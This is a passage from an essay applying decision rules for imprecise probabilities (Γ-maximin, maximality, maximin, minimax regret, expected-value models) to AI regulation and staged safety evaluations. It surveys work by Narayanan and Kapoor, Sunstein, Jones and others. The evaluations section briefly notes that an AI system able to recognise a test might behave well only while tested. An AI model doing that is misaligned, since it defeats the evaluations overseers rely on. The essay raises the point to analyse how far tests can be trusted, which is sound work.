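Foresight rescues Γ-maximin from the two tickets but not from the safety test, where it was foresight that led the government to avoid free evidence. The trouble is that its preferences change when the result arrives. Consider three plans it could make before running the original test, the one that might work backwards:

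| Plan | Lowest expected utility | Highest expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Proceed whatever the result | 40 | 40 |
| Proceed after a pass, halt after a flag | −31 | 67 |
| Halt whatever the result | 0 | 0 |

Before the test, Γ-maximin favours proceeding whatever the result. But once the test has flagged the system, the government prefers to halt, even though it knew a flag was possible. Decision theorists call this *dynamic inconsistency*.

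Before the test, any function that makes a flag alarming also makes a pass reassuring. The two effects cancel exactly, so every function gives "proceed whatever the result" the same value, 40. After a flag, the possibility of a pass can no longer offset it, and the government considers only how bad a flag could be.

A government that maximises expected utility can't reverse its plan in this way. The plans in the top two rows differ only in what it does after a flag, so whichever plan it prefers at the start, it must still prefer once a flag has appeared. This is the principle about mixtures from the previous section, which Γ-maximin gives up. Seidenfeld showed in 1988 that giving it up can lead a foresighted person to pay to avoid information. With Joseph Kadane and Mark Schervish, he later gave examples that depend on dilation.

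Each available remedy has a drawback. The government can predict its own later choices and plan around them, which makes it consistent but leads it to refuse the test. Or it can commit in advance to proceeding whatever the result, which secures the 40 units but makes the test pointless. Grünwald and Halpern, in *When Ignorance is Bliss*, defend ignoring even relevant information in some such cases, because this avoids dilation.

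The government could also widen its original credal set until its plans and later choices agree. The wider set would have to include every combination of how often the test flags a system and how probable danger is after each result. The probability of danger before the test would then range from about 2 to 44 percent, so the government would halt from the start. Its plans and choices would be consistent, but it would have discarded the one thing it firmly knew, that the probability was 10 percent.

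Bradley and Steele prefer to change the decision rule. They prove that accepting free evidence is always permissible under maximality, which permits any policy that no single alternative beats under every probability function in the credal set. By Good's theorem, each committee member would want the evidence if that member alone could choose how to use it. Maximality will later permit whatever that member would choose, so no member can be sure that the committee will do worse by learning.

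Maximality improves on a rule that can require ignorance, but it still allows a government to pay to remain ignorant. It also allows the government to run the test and then halt whatever the result, because all three policies are permissible after either one. That would reduce an expected 40 units to zero. Bradley and Steele accept the first of these consequences and argue that no plausible rule for imprecise credences does better.

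### Policies that depend on evaluations

Under a staged AI policy, a government might let a company train a system, require a safety evaluation, and then decide whether to allow its release. This approach relies on the evaluation being helpful, which the examples above suggest depends heavily on how well the government understands the test.

Suppose researchers first try the test on systems whose faults they already know, perhaps because they planted them. They find that its hit rate is between 0.7 and 0.9 and its false-alarm rate between 0.2 and 0.3. With the same starting probability of 10 percent:

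| | Unvalidated test | Validated test |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of danger after a flag | 2–33% | 21–33% |
| Probability of danger after a pass | 1–47% | 1–5% |
| Best policy after a flag | Depends on the rule | Halt |
| Best policy after a pass | Depends on the rule | Proceed |
| Expected utility of testing under Γ-maximin (40 without a test) | 0 | 48 |

After a flag, Halt now has the highest expected utility at every probability in the range, and after a pass, Proceed does. Γ-maximin, maximality and expected utility therefore all lead to the same choice, and even the most cautious of these governments would give up as much as 8 units for the test. So it may be worth paying to measure an evaluation's error rates before spending more on running it.

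But those error rates have to hold for the system being evaluated. Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones, and a system that can recognise a test might behave well only while being tested. If the true hit rate could be as low as 0.2, a pass is no longer strong evidence that the system has no fault.

The government also needs to trust whoever will read the results. Neth's *Rational Aversion to Information* shows that people with precise credences can be rationally required to refuse free and relevant evidence if they aren't certain they will update on it correctly. For example, a weak test might flag 55 percent of dangerous systems and 50 percent of safe ones. A flag should raise the probability of danger only from 10 to 11 percent, so the government should still proceed. But if it expects a future minister to panic and halt after any flag, running the test lowers its expected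 utility from 40 to 22.5. It would do better not to test, or to decide in advance how much weight to give a flag.

Fixing the response in advance also helps when the range is an imprecise credence. Before the evaluation, officials can write down what they will do after each result and check whether they would still want to do it once the result is in. If they would not, they have found a reversal like the one above in time to improve the test, change the rule or make the commitment binding. If they would choose the same policy after every result, the evaluation has no value for this decision, however much they learn about the system.

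## Which rule governments should use

Even if everyone accepts the imagined expert's estimate of 10 to 25 percent, different decision rules lead to different policies. In the payoff table, Proceed yields a gain of 100 units if the AI system is safe and a loss of 500 if it is dangerous. Halt yields zero either way, and Safeguards falls in between. AI policy scholars disagree about which rule governments should use here, and some think officials should leave the probabilities out altogether.

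### Leaving the probabilities out

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should ignore estimates of extinction risk from AI. They first argue that a state shouldn't limit people's freedom because of a belief that reasonable people can reject, so an official who restricts AI based on a forecast must be able to explain where the number came from.

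They don't think anyone can explain the number. Forecasters have looked to animal extinctions and the industrial revolution as past cases, but we can't learn from either whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Forecasters also have no tested theory to derive the number from, unlike astronomers estimating the risk from asteroids. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to large ones. Data from nuclear tests help them calculate how big an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin the world's harvests.

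A forecaster could still cite a good record as a reason to be trusted. Narayanan and Kapoor answer with a thought experiment about two forecasters who know the true probability of every event they forecast, with those probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent. One always reports the true probability, and the other does too, except that he reports 1 percent whenever the true probability is lower. It would take about a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic scoring rule, or about a trillion under the Brier score, to be 95 percent sure that the first forecaster would score better. So a forecaster can have an excellent record while habitually assigning 1 percent to one-in-a-million risks.

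This argument is strong for tiny risks but much weaker for a range of 10 to 25 percent. By the same formula, detecting a forecaster who never went below 10 percent would take roughly ten thousand forecasts under the logarithmic rule, or a million under the Brier score. The world-politics tournament described earlier collected 888,328 forecasts. It is harder to establish whether skill in one subject carries over to another. As Narayanan and Kapoor point out, we wouldn't believe an accurate election forecaster who announced, without evidence, that aliens were about to land.

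They also suspect that the published figures are too high. People who think AI will change the world are more likely to study it, and the logarithmic rule gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero probability to something that then happens. They conclude that an unsure forecaster should report the high end of their range, but the rule rewards reporting the mean, as they acknowledge in a footnote. A government that maximises expected utility also needs the mean.

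The law professor Matthew Tokson (2024), in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, replies that governments have acted on climate change and pandemics without exact probabilities. He also thinks the parts of an AI catastrophe have precedents. Computers already beat people at chess and Go, one system trained to sort data learned to delete it instead, and invasive species have wiped out native ones. A forecaster can estimate the probability of each part and multiply them. These precedents show that history is relevant, but they help more in judging whether each step is possible than in judging whether its probability is 5 percent or 50.

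A reader commenting on the essay raised a more serious difficulty. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, but if nobody can estimate that risk, it's hard to see how they know this. In a footnote, they put the burden of proof on those who want to restrict freedom. That is a reasonable way to decide who must give reasons, but it doesn't reduce the danger.

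Their later work puts more weight on alternatives to restriction. *AI as Normal Technology*, which they published with the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, still gives no probabilities. It recommends making the reduction of uncertainty a policy goal in its own right and building resilience against catastrophes of any kind. The institute's follow-up, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, bases its argument about deliberate misuse on whether AI helps attackers more than defenders. Attackers can use a new technology before businesses adopt it, which may take years.

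### Planning for the worst case

Tokson recommends maximin, the worst-case rule. He says that a majority of AI experts give extinction or something equally bad at least a 10 percent chance. His figure probably comes from a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers. The economist Charles Jones (2025) reports in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* that the median answer in that survey was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question.

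Tokson's two arguments are also in tension. The usual case for maximin is that nobody can assign probabilities, but he argues that experts can. And maximin would favour halting the project in the payoff table, whereas the Californian bill he supports would only have set basic safety requirements for developers.

In *Maximin* (2020), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls maximin, in general, "a terrible idea for regulatory policy", though he allows exceptions. Sometimes ordinary cost-benefit analysis also supports removing the worst case, because that case is fairly likely or extremely bad. Maximin may also make sense when very bad outcomes are more probable than moderately bad ones, or when officials can't assign probabilities at all.

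Sunstein returns to Knightian uncertainty in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (2024). The philosopher John Rawls defended maximin for people who have no reliable probabilities, care very little about what they could gain above a guaranteed minimum, and face outcomes they could hardly accept. Sunstein thinks this defence may be trivial. If people can remove a possible catastrophe by giving up almost nothing, they don't need a special rule to justify doing so. Most real precautions require giving up a lot, and then people do care about the gains they would lose.

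Sunstein asks how much worse the worst case is than the alternatives and how much society loses by avoiding it. If a new technology would bring between a $10 million loss and a $2 billion gain each year, maximin would ban it to avoid the $10 million loss. Or suppose a society faces many potential catastrophes of unknown probability, along with other serious dangers that are up to 90 percent likely. If it spent everything on removing even one of the potential catastrophes, it might have nothing left for the dangers whose probability it knew.

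Giving up AI has a worst case too, such as losing the medical treatments mentioned earlier. Supporters of maximin once used genetically modified crops and nuclear power as examples, but Sunstein says those examples now look badly out of date. Strict rules on modified crops might have kept cheap food from very poor people.

A defender of maximin can reply that extinction is permanent, while a delayed cure can still arrive. This is a good reason to assign a very large loss to the case where AI is dangerous, but it doesn't justify ignoring how likely that case is. Stephen Gardiner, a follower of Rawls, would apply maximin only to realistic threats, and deciding which threats are realistic already takes a rough judgment of probability.

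Sunstein uses the term *bounded uncertainty* for what the imagined expert describes, where we know only that a probability lies within a range, such as between 10 and 20 percent. When the bounds allow it, he would compare a measure's cost with the whole range of its benefits. For example, he would have the government adopt a rule that costs $100 million and has benefits between $150 million and $5 billion. He accepts that maximin can be excessive when there are bounds, since it could require officials to remove a danger whose probability is known to be at most 0.05 percent.

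He still concludes that strong protective measures are reasonable, including for AI, when it would be unwise to wait for more information about a possible catastrophe. If we take too many precautions, he says, "well, so be it". But that's hard to reconcile with his own warnings. The imagined expert gives the system a 75 to 90 percent chance of being safe, and a government gives up 100 units each time it halts a safe one.

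### How much risk would faster growth justify?

Expected-value models count the gains from AI as well as the losses. In Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner's *The Economics of p(doom)* (2026), a planner who wants the best for humanity has to decide whether to let AI run the economy. If people stay in charge, consumption grows by 1.75 percent a year and AI poses no risk of extinction. If AI takes over, growth could reach 30 percent a year, but there is a probability *p* that everyone dies immediately, which means zero welfare in the model.

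Call total welfare W₀ without the takeover and W₁ with it, if people survive. The planner is indifferent when (1 − *p*) × W₁ = W₀, so the highest acceptable risk is:

*p* = 1 − W₀/W₁

The result depends mainly on how much extra consumption is worth to people who are already rich. The model measures the value of consumption *C* as:

u(C) = (C^(1−θ) − 1) / (1 − θ)

Here θ measures aversion to risk. As θ approaches 1, the formula becomes a logarithm, so each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare. If θ is above 1, welfare cannot rise above a ceiling, however much consumption grows. Growiec and Prettner prefer a θ of 1.5 and discount the future by 3 percent a year.

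| θ | Highest acceptable risk of immediate extinction | The same, if people today consume 100 times the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 64% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 6.2% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 0.5% |

The last column isn't in their paper. It tests an assumption about the minimum level of consumption, at which life has no value in the model. Their published figures fit the formula only if people today consume about 47,000 times that minimum, which would be $1 a year for someone who spends $47,000 a year. At a θ of 1.5, this person already has 99.5 percent of the welfare that unlimited wealth could bring, so the planner refuses to gamble. If people today consume 100 times the minimum instead, they have 90 percent of that welfare, and the acceptable risk is about 22 times higher.

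If the imagined expert's range were for immediate extinction, its width wouldn't change the planner's decision. At a θ of 1.5 or 2, the planner would refuse at both 10 and 25 percent in either column, and at a θ of 1 would accept at both. The dispute would then be about θ. Growiec and Prettner take their preferred value from studies of individual choices, and warn that the same value may not apply to how humanity should treat the risk of extinction.

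The answer also changes if AI lowers ordinary death rates as well as making people richer. Jones found in earlier work that fairly large extinction risks can then be worth taking. Growiec and Prettner reply that AI could also raise other risks, for example by designing deadly pathogens.

### How much to spend on reducing the risk

In his 2025 paper, Jones assumes that companies will build advanced AI anyway and asks how much a country should pay to make it safer. US agencies value a life at about $10 million when they write safety rules. At that rate, avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than annual GDP per person (about $85,000). During the Covid-19 pandemic, Americans gave up about 4 percent of GDP in response to a death rate of about 0.3 percent.

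His basic model has a one-time 1 percent risk of extinction after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of this risk, and each full year of GDP spent halves the removable risk that remains. The calculation leaves out the value of future generations. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for the ten years, which would lower the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent.

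Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different inputs, including a risk drawn evenly from 0 to 2 percent. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP, but in a third of the simulations it was zero, because the risk was tiny or the spending did little good. The 8.1 percent is the average of what governments would spend if each knew the inputs to its own simulation, but a real government has to choose one budget without knowing them.

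A bigger problem with the 15.8 percent is that the model seems to count ten years of lost consumption as if they were one. Over ten years, 15.8 percent of annual GDP adds up to 1.58 years of GDP, or about $134,000 per person. In return, each person's risk of death falls by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million a life.

We can redo the sum without the model. A full year of GDP, spread over the decade, would remove a quarter of the risk (half of the removable half):

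| Extinction risk without spending | Risk removed | Value per person | Cost per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.25 points | $25,000 | $85,000 |
| 10% | 2.5 points | $250,000 | $85,000 |
| 25% | 6.25 points | $625,000 | $85,000 |

Very heavy spending therefore passes at both ends of the imagined expert's range but fails at Jones's own 1 percent. Smaller budgets also fail at 1 percent, because even the first dollar buys only 41 cents' worth of safety.

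Jones told Dave Gilson (2026), who writes for Stanford's business school, that even a 1 percent risk justifies economically large action, and that the right amount is "way bigger than anything we're spending now". He may still be right. His paper assumes the first research projects are hardly more effective than later ones, but in a field that has received little money, the first projects could be far better value. A modest allowance for future people, which triples the value of survival in one of Jones's examples, also raises the return on the first dollar to about $1.22.

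Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley observe in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that if the far future counts heavily enough, governments should reduce existential risk even if that requires extreme sacrifices from people alive now. They don't think a democratic government can act on that argument. They also don't think it needs to, because ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more to reduce the risk. Under Jones's assumptions about how effective the spending would be, that is true if the probability of catastrophe is 10 percent, but not if it is 1 percent.

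### Bounds instead of exact figures

The economist Charles Manski objects to the kind of precision these models need. He calls exact predictions "incredible certitude" when they rest on weak data and unsupported assumptions. One form is "dueling certitudes", in which researchers start from different assumptions and reach contradictory exact answers. The sceptics' 0.12 percent and the concerned group's 20 percent look like an example. Manski argues that researchers make such predictions because other scientists reward strong new findings and the public rewards simple recommendations.

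Manski wants researchers to report the bounds that the data and believable assumptions support. Suppose one in ten invited experts answers a survey, and 40 percent of those put the risk of catastrophe above 10 percent. If we assume nothing about the rest, the share among all the invited experts could be from 4 to 94 percent. If we assume that the share among those who didn't reply is within 10 points of 40, the overall share is between 31 and 49 percent. The narrower range is more useful but easier to doubt, a trade-off he calls the Law of Decreasing Credibility.

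Dominitz and Manski's paper also deals with such gaps. Although its title refers to artificial superintelligence, the paper is about missing data, such as survey answers people didn't give and the results of treatments patients didn't receive. It doesn't estimate the odds of an AI catastrophe.

The method is hard to apply to AI catastrophe. Nobody has observed one, so the data alone allow any probability from 0 to 100 percent, and both ends of the expert's range, 10 and 25 percent, must come from assumptions. Those assumptions affect the choice under minimax regret, the rule Manski has often applied to public policy. Minimax regret selects Safeguards with the expert's range but Halt with 0 to 100 percent.

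A supporter of Manski can answer that the same is true of every rule that uses probabilities, and that bounds at least show how much an estimate depends on its assumptions. People who disagree about a forecast may still agree on a wide range. That would be a good reason to ask the imagined expert which assumption gives 10 percent and which gives 25.

### Policies that work across the range

Some policies are worth having wherever in the range the true probability falls. Narayanan and Kapoor end their essay by calling for policies that would help even if the risk is negligible. The reader who questioned their confidence sensibly added that the policies should also help if the risk is high.

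Resilience could pass both tests. Suppose the government can spend 2 units on better defences against cyberattacks and disease, and these defences halve the harm a dangerous system would do. Proceed is then worth 98 if the system is safe and −252 if it's dangerous. Its expected utility falls from 63 when the probability of danger is 10 percent to 10.5 when it is 25 percent. Proceed still beats Safeguards and Halt at every point in that range, even if Safeguards has the same defences. The government could stop arguing about the probability, because even a cautious rule such as Γ-maximin would lead it to proceed.

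Even a small probability of danger justifies buying these defences. Combined with Proceed, they save 250 units if the system is dangerous, so they are worth buying whenever the probability of danger is above 0.8 percent. They could be worth buying even if that probability were zero, provided they also stop human hackers and natural epidemics.

But the example assumes that the defences halve the harm. If they reduce it by only a tenth, Proceed is worth −39.5 at 25 percent, and the best policy again depends on the probability. Better hospitals and software might well halve the harm from an engineered virus, but it's much less clear that they would halve the harm from a superintelligent system that nobody can control. The dispute over resilience is therefore partly about which catastrophe to expect.

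A p(doom) doesn't measure how much any policy would reduce the harm. Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay compares AI with asteroids. We can estimate the chance of an impact if nobody tries to deflect the asteroid, and then ask how much a deflection mission would help. AI has no such baseline, because people build it, and companies work on controlling their systems anyway to sell them. An official should ask experts for the probability of catastrophe under each policy the government might adopt.

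Officials may also want to wait. The US guidance for regulators that applied until 2023 let agencies consider delaying a decision while they gathered data, with a reminder that delay has costs too. Sunstein notes that an agency without enough information to decide usually can't calculate the cost of waiting either.

All of this assumes the government's list of outcomes is complete. *Dark Speculation* (2025) argues that for the most advanced AI, nobody can list all the events that matter, let alone give them probabilities. If halting could do harm in a way no one has imagined, the zero for Halt in the table is wrong, and every decision rule will use the wrong figure. The paper recommends that analysts systematically invent disasters and then estimate their losses and probabilities. That should make the list longer, though nobody can know when it's complete.

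### Who decides how cautious to be

Several of these methods include a number that measures caution, such as α in α-maxmin and θ in Growiec and Prettner's model. Facts about AI don't determine what these numbers should be. Manski cites the economist Paul Samuelson, who thought economists should work out what follows from a society's values and leave the choice of values to society.

Growiec and Prettner expect political leaders and the heads of AI companies to decide whether to deploy such a system. They think these people's careers suggest an exceptionally low aversion to existential risk, and that competition may push them to gamble anyway. A few people could then make a far less cautious choice for everyone than most people would make themselves.

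Narayanan and Kapoor use their principle of legitimacy to limit governments, but it applies to companies too. If a state needs a justification that reasonable people can accept before it restricts a company, the company arguably needs one before it exposes those people to a risk. Someone who doesn't accept "10 percent" as a reason to halt may not accept "well under 10 percent" as a reason to proceed either.

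Governments already set some numbers of this kind publicly, such as the $10 million value of a life. A legislature could set α the same way, preferably before the experts report, so that nobody can choose α to get the policy they already wanted. With the imagined expert's range, each of the three policies comes out best for some values of α, so the legislature's vote would determine the policy.

The legislature could instead set no number and require only that a policy be best for at least one probability in the range. But with a range of 10 to 25 percent, this test permits Proceed, Safeguards and Halt, and widening the range never rules out more policies. Officials could therefore choose almost any policy and still follow the rule.

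Few voters will have an opinion about α, but they may have one about the worst result they're prepared to risk. Sunstein describes research in which people chose a principle for distributing goods and services. Most chose the highest average that still left everyone with a decent minimum, rather than the highest possible average or the best possible deal for the worst-off.

A government could similarly rule out any AI policy whose expected utility could fall below, say, −20, and then choose the remaining policy that does best at the middle of the range. That would exclude Proceed, which could fall to −50, and select Safeguards. People may want a stricter limit for extinction than for income, so the government would have to ask them.
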